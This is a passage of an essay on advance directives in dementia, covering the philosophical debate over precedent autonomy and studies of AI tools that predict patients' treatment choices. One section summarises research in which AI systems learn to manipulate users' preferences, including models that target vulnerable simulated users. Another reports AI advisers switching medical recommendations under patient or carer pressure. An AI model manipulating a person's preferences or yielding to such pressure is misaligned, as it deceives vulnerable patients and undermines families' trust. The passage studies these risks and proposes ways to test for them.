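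The film also covers only the last stage of the disease. Suppose Ruth watched it at 71 and chose comfort care. Her daughter should not apply that choice to Ruth's pneumonia at 80, because Ruth can still talk, walk and enjoy her kitchen. Her record should include which film she saw and what she thought it showed. The record would be more useful if she had also watched someone with moderate dementia on a good day and a bad one, and answered separately for that stage.

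## Whether recorded or later preferences should guide the proxy

A person who recorded a refusal may seem content when the time comes to apply it. A teaching case in the University of Washington's *Advance Care Planning & Advance Directives* describes a woman with chronic kidney disease who told her daughters that if she ever had dementia, she "wouldn't want to live like that". Years later she had dementia and lived in a nursing home, where she did not recognise her family or friends but enjoyed company and the home's cat. When her kidneys stopped working, the staff asked her daughters whether to start dialysis.

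She may have been predicting that dementia would make her miserable, in which case her pleasure in the cat suggests she was wrong. Or she may have meant that she did not want to live without knowing her own children, however cheerful she was. Her pleasure in the cat is no evidence against that, because that wish doesn't depend on her mood.

### Mistaken forecasts and lasting values

Most refusals of care rest on both a prediction and a value judgment. A man might refuse to move into a care home because he expects to be lonely there and thinks loneliness is the worst thing about old age. If he would have plenty of company there, that value judgment no longer supports the refusal. A proxy who moves him is correcting a factual mistake, which he would probably have done himself with better information.

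Some standards do not depend on how the person will feel. A lifelong vegetarian with dementia may happily eat a bacon sandwich, but her principle concerned animals, so her enjoyment does not prove it mistaken. Her family might still let her eat the sandwich, but they would be overriding her value and should not tell themselves that she had changed her mind.

Many reasons combine a concern with a guess about the facts. "I don't want to be a burden to my daughter" expresses concern for the daughter and a guess about how hard caregiving would be for her. If the daughter is coping well, she can correct the guess, but she can't dismiss her parent's concern.

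People can separate the two while competent by answering one more question about each important refusal: "If you turned out to be content in that situation, would you still refuse?" Ruth's contentment now would count against her refusal if she had replied, "No, I'd be glad to be wrong," but not if she had replied, "Yes, even then." "I don't know" would also be useful, because her daughter would then know that Ruth had not meant to settle the matter.

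Without such an answer, a proxy has to infer the reason from the rest of the record. Research on forecasting describes average errors, so it cannot show whether Ruth's refusal was based on a forecast.

### Why an earlier decision might still bind

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin gave the best-known defence of following the earlier decision. In *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, Dworkin (1986) asks why we let competent people make choices that are bad for them. One answer, which he calls the evidentiary view, is that people usually know their own interests best. On that view, a directive about dementia has little authority, because people are poor judges of their interests in circumstances they have never experienced. Dworkin accepted this point about judgment, which is also the main lesson of the forecasting research, but he did not think that autonomy depended on good forecasts.

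Dworkin rejected the evidentiary view because we also let people act against what they believe is good for them. Smokers who wish they didn't smoke may go on smoking, and a patient may give up treatment so that someone needier can have it. He preferred an "integrity view", on which autonomy lets people shape their lives according to their own character and convictions. People do this when they decide in advance how others will treat them in dementia. Precedent autonomy is the authority that this earlier decision has over later care.

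Dworkin tests the idea on a Jehovah's Witness who signs a document refusing blood, even if he later begs for it.

- *He begs while competent.* Doctors should give him the blood, because he has changed his mind.
- *He begs while temporarily deranged by an accident, and will be appalled when he recovers.* Dworkin thinks that giving him the blood would violate his autonomy.
- *He begs while competent, but will be appalled tomorrow.* Doctors should still give him the blood, so his future regret cannot be what decided the case of derangement.

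Dworkin concludes that the man's ability to change his mind is decisive. An earlier decision stands until the person revises it while still in charge of their life. The argument has a gap because the third version shows that regret alone does not justify withholding the blood, but not that incapacity alone does. The deranged man will recover and have to live with what the doctors did, whereas a person with advanced dementia will not.

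In *Life's Dominion* (1993), Dworkin also distinguished two kinds of interest, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. Experiential interests are interests in pleasant experiences, such as a good meal, and they end when the person can no longer enjoy the experience. Critical interests are interests in having what one values come about. For example, if a sailor wants his wooden boat to survive him, it makes sense to look after it for his sake even when he is dead. Dworkin thought a person's critical interests could survive dementia in the same way.

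Dworkin's main example was Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease whom a medical student had described as one of the happiest people he had ever known. *The Importance of Being Important* (2009) sets out Dworkin's question of whether to follow a directive that Margo signed years earlier, when she was fully competent. He imagined that the directive refused life-saving treatment, and he thought that respecting her autonomy required others to follow it. He had admitted in 1986 that such conclusions were "austere". People might be unable to deny treatment to a patient who pleads for it, and they might have good reasons to give it, but he thought that doing so would violate the patient's autonomy.

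A more recent defence, *Personhood, Critical Interests, and the Moral Imperative of Advance Directives*, argues that a directive represents the "whole person", with all the relationships and values of the years before dementia. But Margo's happy years with dementia are also part of her whole life, and that description doesn't show how much they should count. The sailor's boat is also an easier case than Margo's, because preserving it takes nothing from him. If others follow Margo's directive, she loses a life she is enjoying.

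Dworkin's theory of precedent autonomy requires an actual past decision that contemplated the person's present circumstances, and he thought it wrong to infer one from their habits. A life story, a values form or a P4's prediction could therefore help a proxy judge Ruth's best interests, but none would count as an exercise of precedent autonomy. A record designed to meet his requirement would distinguish decisions from mere answers to questions, and would give the circumstances and conviction behind each decision.

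At 71, Ruth could have written, "Once I have dementia, don't send me to hospital to keep me alive. I don't want to end with years in which other people run my life, even if I'm content by then." That would be a decision based on a value, and it would lead her daughter to choose the tablets. Ruth's statement that she would risk a fall to stay at home is less clearly a decision, because she was answering a chatbot's hypothetical question.

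Ruth's daughter would also have to ask whether Ruth has lost enough ability for the earlier decision to override her current preferences. Dworkin meant the general capacity to live by one's own values, not the capacity to make a particular choice. He thought that people with mild dementia kept this general capacity if their choices were fairly stable and fitted their earlier character. Ruth's dementia is moderate, but her dislike of being hurried has lasted nine years, so she is a borderline case even on Dworkin's test.

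### What the present person still has at stake

Rebecca Dresser, a legal scholar, argued in 1986 that a decision made today can affect only the present and the future, so nobody can now do anything about a patient's unfulfilled past interests, however sad that is. Dworkin's sailor is a good reply to this argument. Dresser's response to him, *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995), argued more narrowly that others should sometimes disregard directives to hasten death when patients can still enjoy and take part in their lives. One of her reasons was that nobody can be well informed about their own dementia before it begins.

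This reason is strong when the directive depends on a forecast, but weaker when the person has written "even if I'm content by then", because they have already allowed for the possibility Dresser raises. Dresser could still argue that the person did not understand what they were giving up, and a proxy that sees a cheerful Margo may well agree.

For Dresser's purposes, the most valuable record would be one that carers keep after the person loses capacity, with dated notes on what Ruth enjoys, what frightens her and what calms her. Her daughter would then compare the extra chance of more months in the kitchen with the fear Ruth would feel on the ward. For the move, the daughter could learn more from a trial week in a care home than from the old record. She should look at how Ruth eats and sleeps as well as whether she smiles, and remember that the first week is often the hardest.

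Jaworska (1999), in *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, takes a position between the two. She disputes Dworkin's assumptions that people with dementia can no longer form critical interests and that they have lost the capacity for autonomy. Dworkin's idea of that capacity combines holding values with working out how to act on them. Alzheimer's disease can damage a woman's short-term memory so badly that she cannot plan a visit to her sister, even though she cares about her as much as ever. Jaworska thinks the values a person still holds should guide their care, and the surrogate should work out how to act on them.

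This makes it important to distinguish valuing something from liking it. Jaworska says one sign of valuing something is thinking it would be a mistake to stop caring about it. Ruth's "I like my kitchen" could express a simple pleasure. But if she scolded a carer for hurrying another old woman, her dislike of being hurried would look more like a conviction about how to treat people. A record for Jaworska's purposes would list Ruth's values and describe how each one shows in what she says and does, so her daughter could recognise the ones that survive. On that basis, a care home that rushes its residents would be wrong for Ruth, whatever she once wrote about safety.

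Even simple choices may deserve protection. In a reply to Dworkin described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Seana Shiffrin treats the ability to control one's experiences by choosing as a central part of autonomy. *Advance decisions in dementia* likewise argues that people with dementia keep some right to make their own choices, because choosing gives them a sense of liberty. These arguments are convincing for choices about mealtimes and clothes, but less so for Ruth's choice about the ward, because she can't connect going there with getting better.

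Jaworska's approach has a problem when only some of a person's values survive. A woman may once have cared about her family but cared more about independence. If dementia removes her concern for independence, her family takes priority by default, although she never decided that it mattered more. Franklin-Hall addresses this in *Remaining True to Ourselves*. Under his "Revision Model", a person's current values ordinarily have authority, but former values can still matter to someone who now cares only about simpler things. A proxy could therefore check whether the person gave up a value or lost the ability to think about it.

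This question matters for Ruth's move. She had said she would never ask her daughter to look after her full time, because doing that for her own mother had exhausted her. At 80 she no longer mentions this, and she is delighted whenever her daughter stays the night. This is probably because she can't keep the risk of exhausting her daughter in mind, not because she has decided it is acceptable, so the old wish should still count.

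Jaworska also considered people who can no longer value anything but still have an interest in living. In her Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, she argues that this interest should prevail over a weak earlier preference to die, such as one based on a wish to avoid complicating relations with relatives the person did not much care for. More controversially, she thinks it should also prevail over some serious earlier interests. A proxy can't make this comparison unless the record shows how strongly the person held each preference.

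When a directive is vague, the person's present preferences can count for more. In *Alzheimer's Advance Directives and Interpretive Authority*, Barzun supports enforcing directives in general, but argues that when one is vague, the proxy may reassess the patient's whole life, including who they are with dementia. Ruth's "I would not want to be kept going for the sake of it" seems vague enough to allow this. Her daughter could reasonably conclude that another year of cooking would not be for the sake of it.

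### Choosing for a self one has never been

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul raised a problem that better forecasting would not remove. Some experiences, such as having a first child or, in an imaginary case, becoming a vampire, teach people something they could not have learned any other way and also change what they care about. Before the change, people cannot know what the new life will be like for them. Even if they could, they would have to decide whether to judge it by their current standards or by those they will have afterwards. Vampires may all be delighted with their lives, but they are using standards they acquired by becoming vampires.

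Dementia fits this description fairly well. Ruth could not have known at 71 what it would be like, and it may have changed her standards as well as her abilities. Reports from contented people with dementia would have helped her predict her mood, but not decide whether she wanted to be content by those standards. Paul argues that someone facing such a choice can instead ask whether they want to discover who they will become. This question suits parenthood better than dementia, because a new parent can appreciate the discovery and a person with advanced dementia may not be able to.

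Paul's argument suggests two entries for a values record, though she did not design one. Ruth could list the few things she would refuse no matter how she later felt about them, and say whether she wanted her later self to decide everything else. If she had written, "If I've become someone who likes company at breakfast, let her have it," her daughter could take Ruth's enjoyment of a trial week seriously without feeling disloyal. The same entry would help less with the pneumonia, because Ruth cannot now decide about hospital treatment.

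### Which self an AI proxy should serve

An AI system trained to satisfy someone has to measure satisfaction by some set of preferences. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study cases where those preferences change and the system can influence them. In one example, Alice asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, then later tells it to ignore that and order fast food. The assistant could follow either her earlier instruction or her later one. It could also persuade her to stop worrying about her health, so that she would be satisfied with everything it did.

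In their model, each action by the system can change the person's preferences as well as their circumstances. A reward function, *R*, scores each step according to a set of preferences, θ, and the system tries to maximise the total:

*total = Σ R(step t, judged by θ)*

The result depends on whether the designer sets θ to the person's preferences at the start, at each step, or at the end.

An AI proxy that arranges Ruth's meals could let her eat when she likes, or it could spend two months coaxing her into fixed mealtimes, after which she would prefer them. Without coaxing, her preferences would stay the same. By her original preferences, a month of eating when she likes scores 6 and a month of fixed mealtimes scores 2. By her new preferences, a month of fixed mealtimes scores 8.

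| Preferences used for scoring | 5 months, left alone | 5 months, coaxed | 12 months, left alone | 12 months, coaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those at the start | 30 | 10 | 72 | 24 |
| Those she has each month | 30 | 28 | 72 | 84 |
| Those at the end | 30 | 40 | 72 | 96 |

A proxy that follows Ruth's earlier preferences never coaxes her, while one that follows her final preferences always does. If it follows her preferences as they stand each month, coaxing loses it 8 points over the first two months and gains it 2 points a month after that, so coaxing raises its total score once the period is longer than six months. This can happen without any programmer intending it, because training rewards whatever raises the score, including making Ruth easier to please.

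Dementia makes the danger greater, since Ruth may forget that she ever liked eating at odd hours and be unable to complain that someone changed her. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), a later paper by some of the same researchers, supports the concern. Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained language models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving well towards the rest. Because the users were simulated, the experiment shows that this kind of training can produce manipulation, but not how often that happens in care.

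Scoring everything by the original record is also unsafe. Carroll and colleagues show that it can cause "lock-in", where the system works to keep or restore the person's original preferences. If Ruth began to enjoy a lunch club that served at noon, a proxy following her record from 71 would have a reason to discourage her. Serving the earlier preferences can also make the person miserable later. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. A system that serves his original ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there.

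They compare eight objectives, including these three, and find faults in each. One of the others scores actions by the preferences the person would have developed without the AI. For most people this is a sensible way to allow for growth, but Ruth's preferences would have changed through dementia anyway, so it does not settle the dispute between Dworkin and Dresser. Another forbids the system to alter how the person's preferences develop, which may leave it able to do very little. A third looks only one step ahead, which prevents long campaigns of persuasion but not quick tricks such as clickbait. It is also possible to name one set of preferences as correct, but someone has to choose it.

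The most cautious objective allows the AI to act only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing under every set of preferences the person could come to have. Carroll and colleagues admit that doing nothing may often be the only option left. In medicine, doing nothing can also harm the patient. If the proxy doesn't send Ruth to hospital because some preferences she could come to have count against it, her pneumonia gets worse.

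This suggests how to stop the AI from quietly choosing between Ruth's recorded and later preferences, though it doesn't settle which a designer should have it follow. Its developers should not train it on how content Ruth seems with its decisions. Her daughter should also keep a dated note of Ruth's habits from before the proxy started. If Ruth's wishes then shift towards whatever is cheapest or easiest to arrange, her daughter can ask whether the proxy caused the change.

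### Asking people how much leeway they grant

People can settle part of this dispute themselves by recording how much leeway their proxy has to depart from their wishes. In *How Strictly Do Dialysis Patients Want Their Advance Directives Followed?* (1992), Sehgal and colleagues asked 150 dialysis patients whether they would want dialysis if they developed advanced Alzheimer's disease, and how much leeway their doctor and surrogate should have to override that choice in their best interests. Thirty-nine per cent gave no leeway, 19% a little, 11% a lot and 31% complete leeway. The patients also disagreed about which considerations should count, such as pain, the possibility of a new treatment and the cost to their family. A proxy that assumed every patient wanted strict obedience would have been wrong about most of them, as would one that assumed complete leeway.

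Hospital patients seem even more willing to let others decide. Puchalski, Zhong and colleagues (2000), in *Patients who want their family and physician to make resuscitation decisions*, analysed answers from two American studies of older or seriously ill inpatients. In one study 363 of 513 patients (71%), and in the other 504 of 646 (78%), said that if they lost capacity they would want their family and doctor to make resuscitation decisions rather than follow the patient's own stated preferences. The question offered no middle position, so some of these patients may have wanted their family to start from what they had said. Kim and Kjervik (2005), in *Deferred decision making*, report a similar 77% among 362 seriously ill patients in pain, but their data came from one of the same projects, so the result is not independent confirmation.

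Patients who did not want resuscitation were more likely to leave the decision to others. This complicates the earlier finding that refusals tend to be more stable than requests, because a person may hold the same view for years without intending it as an order.

Hawkins, Ditto and colleagues (2005), in *Micromanaging Death*, concluded that very few people want the tight control over their care that standard directives imply. They recommended that patients and surrogates discuss leeway directly, because surrogates often misunderstood how patients wanted decisions made. Ruth's daughter should not assume she has leeway just because most people would grant it.

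People seem willing to give surrogates leeway even after thinking it over carefully. *How Important Is 'Accuracy' of Surrogate Decision-Making for Research Participation?* tested this with people who took part in organised deliberation about surrogates who enrol patients in research. A month later, 71% would give their surrogate leeway even over a risky gene transfer study, a higher share than in the control group. For a vaccine study, deliberation raised the share only briefly. Willingness to leave decisions to a surrogate also varies across cultures. *Preferences for life-sustaining treatments and advance directives among heart failure patients*, a systematic review, found that over half of patients preferred a surrogate to decide, and that this preference was most noticeable in Asian populations.

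Giving a proxy leeway to override recorded preferences should satisfy Dworkin, because it is itself a competent decision about the person's later care. It also lets the proxy protect the person's present interests, as Dresser wants. But 39% of Sehgal's patients gave no leeway, and a proxy for someone like them must still decide whether to follow a written refusal of treatment when the person is now content and could die as a result. The case for following the refusal is strongest when it fits the situation, rests on a value and takes into account that the person might later be content. If it rests on a prediction that has clearly proved wrong, following it does not serve even the interests the person had when writing it.

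These studies all asked about leeway for relatives and doctors, not an AI proxy. People may trust a daughter because she loves them, or want to spare her the guilt of following an instruction she thinks is wrong, and neither reason applies to software. In the interviews about preference predictors, a major theme was that surrogates should keep the decision. Puchalski and colleagues also found that patients who had a surrogate were more likely to leave the decision to family and doctors. The high figures for leeway may therefore be least relevant to people with nobody to decide for them, the group for whom an AI proxy seems most useful. Researchers could find out fairly easily whether people would give an AI system the same leeway by asking Sehgal's question separately about a relative, a doctor and an AI system.

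Until they do, people should be asked for each answer separately, and an AI proxy should treat a blank as giving it no leeway. Ruth might have written beside her refusal of hospital, "My daughter, but not a computer, can overrule this if the doctor expects me home within a fortnight." Beside her wish to stay at home, she might have added, "If my daughter's worn out, she can move me even if I complain." Her daughter could then choose the hospital if the doctor gave that prognosis, and could arrange the move before collapsing from exhaustion. An AI proxy with the same record could remind her daughter of both permissions but not use either itself.

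## How accurately models predict a person's choices

Ruth's permissions cover when her daughter may overrule the record, but not what to do when the record has no answer. Suppose the doctor asks whether Ruth would want resuscitation if her heart stopped in hospital, and she never wrote anything about it. Her daughter would have to predict Ruth's answer, and relatives get such predictions right about two-thirds of the time. An AI proxy could predict it from what similar people choose, from Ruth's record, or with a model trained further on her writing. Researchers have published several tests of such predictions since 2024, most of them small.

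### Three methods

For Rid and Wendler's P3, researchers ask a large, representative sample of the public what they would want in various medical situations, and record facts such as age, gender and insurance status. They then fit a statistical model that relates these facts to the answers. When a patient loses capacity, someone enters the patient's details and the model estimates how likely a person like that is to want the treatment. If 70% of women of Ruth's age and background would refuse resuscitation in moderate dementia, the P3 gives a 70% probability that Ruth would refuse.

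The accuracy of this method depends on how much groups of people differ:

*accuracy = sum over groups of (group's share of the population × share of the group giving its most common answer)*

Suppose a population is split evenly into two groups, and 75% of the first group and 42% of the second want resuscitation. Predicting "yes" for everyone would be right 58.5% of the time. Predicting "yes" for the first group and "no" for the second would be right for 75% of the first and 58% of the second, or 66.5% overall. Dividing people into smaller groups helps only if the new groups differ more and each still contains enough people to survey. A P3 will also be wrong about anyone whose views are unusual for her group, however clearly she expressed them, because it does not use anything she said.

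A language model can use Ruth's record without being retrained. The developer puts the record into the prompt, adds a description of the situation and asks what she would choose. Sim and colleagues built their AI proxy for CPR decisions this way because training a model between rounds would have been too slow for a live session. Their software saved each participant's answers and inserted them into the next prompt. One scenario described a person who was bedbound after chemotherapy. Another described a person in a nursing home after long dependence, with worries about cost and the burden on carers. The model had to return its reasoning, a recommendation, the reasons for it and a plain yes or no.

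Prompting is quick, but small changes in wording can alter the result. Earp and colleagues accept a critic's point that features unrelated to a prompt's content, such as politeness or word choice, often affect how well a model performs. A proxy could run the same question in several wordings and tell the family if the predictions differ.

In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) proposed the P4, which relies on fine-tuning, or continuing to train an existing language model on a smaller, specialised body of text. In Ruth's case, the training would adjust the model's internal numbers until it gave a higher probability to the words she wrote. Earp and colleagues describe changing only the last few layers of the network, so that the model keeps its general command of language while its output takes on features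 of the person's text. Developers can give some material more weight by repeating it more often during training, for example by using Ruth's answers to medical questions five times and her shopping history once.

The material could include emails, social media posts, transcripts of conversations with doctors, answers to questions about hypothetical treatments, and choices from experiments that force people to trade one good thing against another. If the person has already lost capacity, relatives could answer questions about them. Developers could also start from a model trained on population surveys, which would combine the P4 with the P3. Earp and colleagues want the finished system to predict which treatment the person would choose, how strong and certain their preferences are, and how they would like others to make the decision.

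In 2024, the paper offered only indirect evidence that a model could predict a patient's choices. Models fine-tuned on the writings of three of its authors, or of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, had convincingly imitated those people's style and arguments. But a model could sound just like a patient and still be wrong about whether that patient would want resuscitation.

### The Swiss prototype and base rates

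The Swiss proof of concept in NEJM AI, *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, is closest to the P3. The researchers applied machine learning to answers from 1,811 participants in a survey of ageing, which asked whether they would want to be resuscitated if their heart or breathing stopped. One model used only demographic data. Another used information that a hospital's electronic records would probably contain, and a third added richer information about the person's preferences.

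The researchers used fivefold cross-validation so that no model was tested on people it had already learned from. They divided the participants into five parts, trained on four, tested on the fifth, and repeated this until they had tested on every part. All three models predicted the answer better than participants' partners did, with an average accuracy of up to 70.6%.

Like relatives' scores, that figure needs a base rate beside it, meaning the share of people who give the most common answer. *Older adults’ medical preferences for the end of life*, which analysed 1,430 respondents to the same survey, found that 58.6% wanted CPR. If the share was similar among the 1,811, always predicting "yes" would have scored 58.6%. The share of the resulting errors that the best model avoided is:

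*(70.6 − 58.6) ÷ (100 − 58.6) = 0.29, or 29%*

This gain is real but smaller than it looks from the 70.6% accuracy figure alone. On some questions, nearly everyone gives the same answer, which leaves almost nothing to predict. In the same survey, 92.2% of respondents would forgo life-prolonging treatment if there were a high risk of permanent mental incapacity. A model that was 90% accurate on that question would do worse than always guessing that the person would forgo treatment.

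Base rates may also explain why the models beat the partners. *I Wish I Knew* reports that partners in this survey scored an average of 1.9 out of 3 on treatment questions. If the three questions were those about CPR, incapacity, and accepting reduced awareness for better pain relief (which 59.2% would do), someone who always gave the majority's answer would score about 2.1. A large part of a P3's advantage over relatives may come from starting with what most people want.

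The survey answers can also reflect mistaken beliefs about treatment. *Overestimation of Survival Rates of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation* found that respondents who overestimated survival after CPR were more likely to want it. A model trained on these answers learns to reproduce the misunderstanding. It might correctly predict that Ruth would have said yes to CPR on the day of the survey, even though she would have said no if a doctor had explained her chances of survival.

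### Learning from earlier choices

In a discrete choice experiment, a person says which of two treatments they would take when the treatments differ in several ways. Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues, in *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* (2026), tested whether the language model GPT-4 could predict some of a patient's choices from others. Each of the 50 patients made 48 choices between options that varied in expected survival, chance of long-term survival, limits on health, and cost to the patient. Given 28 of a patient's choices as examples, GPT-4 correctly predicted 70.5% of the remaining 20.

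With five examples, accuracy was 53%, barely better than chance. Cheng and colleagues report that it rose to 64% with ten and then levelled off, though the 70% they obtained with 28 suggests a small further gain for nearly three times as many questions. Someone like Ruth could therefore stop after answering about ten well-chosen trade-offs. GPT-4 also did better when the two options differed more obviously, but families need the least help with those choices.

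*Using Artificial Intelligence to Predict Patient's Preferences*, an earlier report of the same work by Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues, found that accuracy varied between patients with a standard deviation of 7.8 percentage points when every patient had the same example questions and 10.9 when the examples were random. Each patient had only 20 test questions, so chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about √(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 20), or 10 points. The results therefore give no reason to think that any patient was unusually easy or hard to predict.

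The team then tested GPT-4 on decisions about accepting a donor kidney. *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, by Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues, reported the results this May. For each of 605 patients, GPT-4 predicted one choice from one, three or five of the patient's other choices. Accuracy was 75.5% with one example and 80.0% with five, so the four extra examples of the patient's choices added 4.5 percentage points. Accuracy with one example was higher than with 28 in the cancer study, so the kidney choices were probably easier to predict, perhaps because most patients wanted the same thing.

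All the patients in these experiments were synthetic. For the kidney study, the researchers fitted a statistical formula to real patients' answers and then generated artificial patients from it. Each artificial patient attaches a certain value to each option and chooses with this probability:

*probability of choosing A = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(value of A − value of B))*

If A is worth 1 unit more than B, the patient chooses A 73% of the time, and if A is worth 3 units more, 95% of the time. Even a perfect predictor would be wrong about a quarter of the time when the difference is 1 unit, so 80% accuracy may be near the maximum for such data. Artificial patients are also more orderly than real ones because they weigh the same features every time, whereas Ruth might reject any option that involves a hospital, whatever else it offers.

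GPT-4 dates from 2023, and much stronger models have replaced it, so its scores are a poor guide to how well current models could predict real patients' choices. Those choices might also be harder to predict than those generated by the formula, or easier if the patients follow firm rules.

### Simulated people and their own consistency

The best-known simulation of real individuals is *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), by Joon Sung Park and colleagues. They interviewed about a thousand Americans for two hours each, put the transcripts into a language model's prompt, and asked it to answer survey questions as each person would. The simulations matched people's answers 85% as well as people matched their own answers when asked again two weeks later. Because people did not fully repeat their answers, the simulations' raw accuracy was lower than the 85% usually reported.

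*Twin-2K-500* (2025) collected more than 2,000 people's answers to over 500 questions and tested how well a language model given some of a person's answers could predict others. Averaged over 17 tasks, the model was right 71.72% of the time. This was 87.67% of the rate at which people matched their own earlier answers, which implies that people matched them roughly 82% of the time.

Dividing by people's own consistency is fair in that nobody can predict random slips, but it makes the model look closer to perfect than it is. Suppose people have settled views on yes-or-no questions but randomly give the wrong answer 10% of the time. Two answers from the same person to the same question would agree 82% of the time, with both right 81% of the time and both wrong 1% of the time. A perfect predictor of the person's settled view would match a single answer 90% of the time. The model's 72% is further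 below that maximum than the ratio implies.

*Twin-2K-500* also compares prompting with fine-tuning. The researchers tried more than a dozen approaches, including different formats, summaries and instructions to reason first, and got similar results. Plain text in the prompt gave the 71.72% accuracy, and a version fine-tuned on 500 examples gave 69.61%. This was a preliminary trial on survey answers, and fine-tuning may work better with decades of one person's letters.

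Personal data seem to improve predictions. In *Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message Effectiveness* (2026), models predicted how people would rate messages meant to help them stop smoking. The models given data about each person, which the researchers call digital twins, chose the exact rating out of five less than half the time (45% to 49%), compared with 20% for random guessing. They also did better than conventional machine learning and than language models without the personal data. Their predictions used more of the scale, which suggests that they were detecting differences between people rather than giving everyone a typical rating. They ordered the messages correctly 66% to 75% of the time, and an ordering may be enough when Ruth's daughter has only two options.

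### Patients, surrogates and the value of different inputs

The NUS Medicine project page *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, from the National University of Singapore, describes a tool that learns from a person's choices in structured scenarios and shows which values led to each suggestion. The page reports 86.7% agreement between participants and an early prototype. It cites a paper by Sim and colleagues, who found the same rate of agreement after participants had seen the AI's recommendation. If both figures come from the same result, the 86.7% partly measures persuasion, and the 75% match with people's original choices is a fairer measure of accuracy.

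P4-DT, a system described in a preprint this August, was compared with human surrogates in a test of 12 patient-surrogate pairs, which is closer to the comparison Ruth's daughter would want. The model predicted 81.7% of the patients' choices correctly, the surrogates 55.0%, and surrogates who had the model's help 61.7%. These percentages are consistent with 60 decisions, five for each pair. Adding scenario choices and free text to the value ratings raised the model's accuracy by 15 points, so its accuracy with ratings alone would have been 66.7%.

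| Who predicted | Correct out of 60 | Accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with all inputs | 49 | 81.7% | 70% to 89% |
| Model with value ratings only | 40 | 66.7% | 54% to 77% |
| Surrogates with the model's help | 37 | 61.7% | 49% to 73% |
| Surrogates alone | 33 | 55.0% | 42% to 67% |

These intervals treat the 60 decisions as independent, but one person's five answers tend to be similar. If the correlation within a person were 0.2, the 60 decisions would carry about as much information as 33 independent ones, and the interval for the full model would widen to between 66% and 91%. The model's lead over the surrogates would probably remain, but that lead may not be typical, because these surrogates did worse than the 68% average in the 2006 review.

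With the model's help, surrogates got a net four more decisions right out of 60, which could easily be luck. If they had simply copied the model, they would have been right 12 more times than they were. They may have distrusted it, or thought they knew the patient better. Either way, a model's accuracy alone is a poor guide to how much it will improve a family's decisions.

The comparison of inputs matters most to someone deciding what to record. The 15-point difference amounts to nine decisions, and the strength of the evidence depends on how many predictions the extra material corrected and how many it made wrong. If it corrected nine and made none wrong, a result this one-sided would occur by chance about 0.4% of the time. If it corrected 15 and made six wrong, that probability would be about 8%. The direction of the difference is still plausible, because Heyland and colleagues found that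 importance ratings were only weakly linked to treatment preferences.

Scenario choices also had an advantage in this test because they resemble the decisions the model had to predict. Ruth's answers about ventilators and feeding tubes would probably help a model predict her answer about dialysis, but they might help very little in predicting her answer about a care home.

Nolan, Balch and colleagues, in *Incorporating patient values in large language model recommendations* (2024), provide some separate support for free text. They invented 50 patients who lacked capacity and faced an urgent decision in critical care, and wrote five sets of values for each, some as numerical rankings, some as written questionnaires and some as short narratives. A language model correctly identified the treatment in question in 44 of the 50 cases. The model also recommended what to do, and three experts scored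 its recommendations from 1 to 5. The average was 3.92 for medical plausibility and 3.58 for reflecting the patient's values. Scores were highest when the values were written as short narratives.

The patients were fictional, so the experts could judge whether a recommendation fitted the documents but could not ask a patient whether it was right. A narrative may also have scored well because it makes a recommendation easier to justify. Even so, both studies suggest that it is better not to rely on ratings alone.

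### Whether stated values change the advice

An AI proxy can mention a person's values without giving them much weight. Basu (2026), in *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, tested this with GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. Each model advised on a cancer case and a heart case. In one version the patient stated no preference. In 12 others the patient made a statement on one of six subjects, such as "Quality of life matters more than length of life". The models rated how aggressive their own recommendation was from 1 to 5, and Basu measured how far the rating moved:

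*sensitivity = size of the change in rating ÷ 4*

The scale allows a change of at most four points. Average sensitivity ranged from 0.13 for Gemini 3 Pro to 0.27 for DeepSeek-R1, or roughly half a point to one point. Basu also describes these shifts as 3% to 7% of the maximum, which does not match the index's 13% to 27%. When Basu could predict which way a preference should move the rating, the rating moved that way in 62.5% of cases for Gemini 3 Pro and in all cases for DeepSeek-R1.

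Every model acknowledged the patient's values every time, so a warm mention of Ruth's kitchen in a reply is no evidence that the kitchen affected the recommendation. With no stated preference, GPT-5.2 averaged 3.5 for aggressiveness, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro averaged 2.0. That 1.5-point difference is larger than any model's average shift in response to a patient. Switching to another company's software might therefore change the advice Ruth's daughter gets more than adding a page to Ruth's record would.

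Basu tried six ways of improving the prompt on GPT-5.2. Making the model list the patient's values before it reasoned slightly reduced its sensitivity. Making it score each treatment against those values raised the number of shifts in the expected direction from four to five out of eight. The study was a pilot with two vignettes and one run of each condition, and the ratings came from the models. It also can't show how far the advice should have moved, since a preference for quality of life may leave the best treatment for chest pain unchanged.

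Models can also change their recommendations too easily when someone prefers a different option. In *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* (2026), a simulated patient talked to an AI adviser over several turns. By the fifth turn, the adviser had switched its recommendation in 14.5% of cases when the patient was neutral and in 45.3% when the patient preferred a medically inferior option. A carer who preferred the inferior option had almost the same effect, raising the rate from 15.2% to 44.7%.

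These experiments used different tasks and measures, so they are hard to compare directly. Together, they suggest that a relative could sway an AI proxy's prediction through repetition alone. Ruth would be represented only by a paragraph in the prompt, while her daughter could keep restating her own view in the conversation. A developer could test for this by giving the proxy a fixed record and having a relative argue against it over several turns. If the predicted choice changes when the relative has offered no new fact about Ruth, the proxy has started to predict what the relative wants.

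### Calibration

A family needs to know how far to trust a particular prediction, which average accuracy does not show. A model's stated confidence can help if the model is calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence should be correct.

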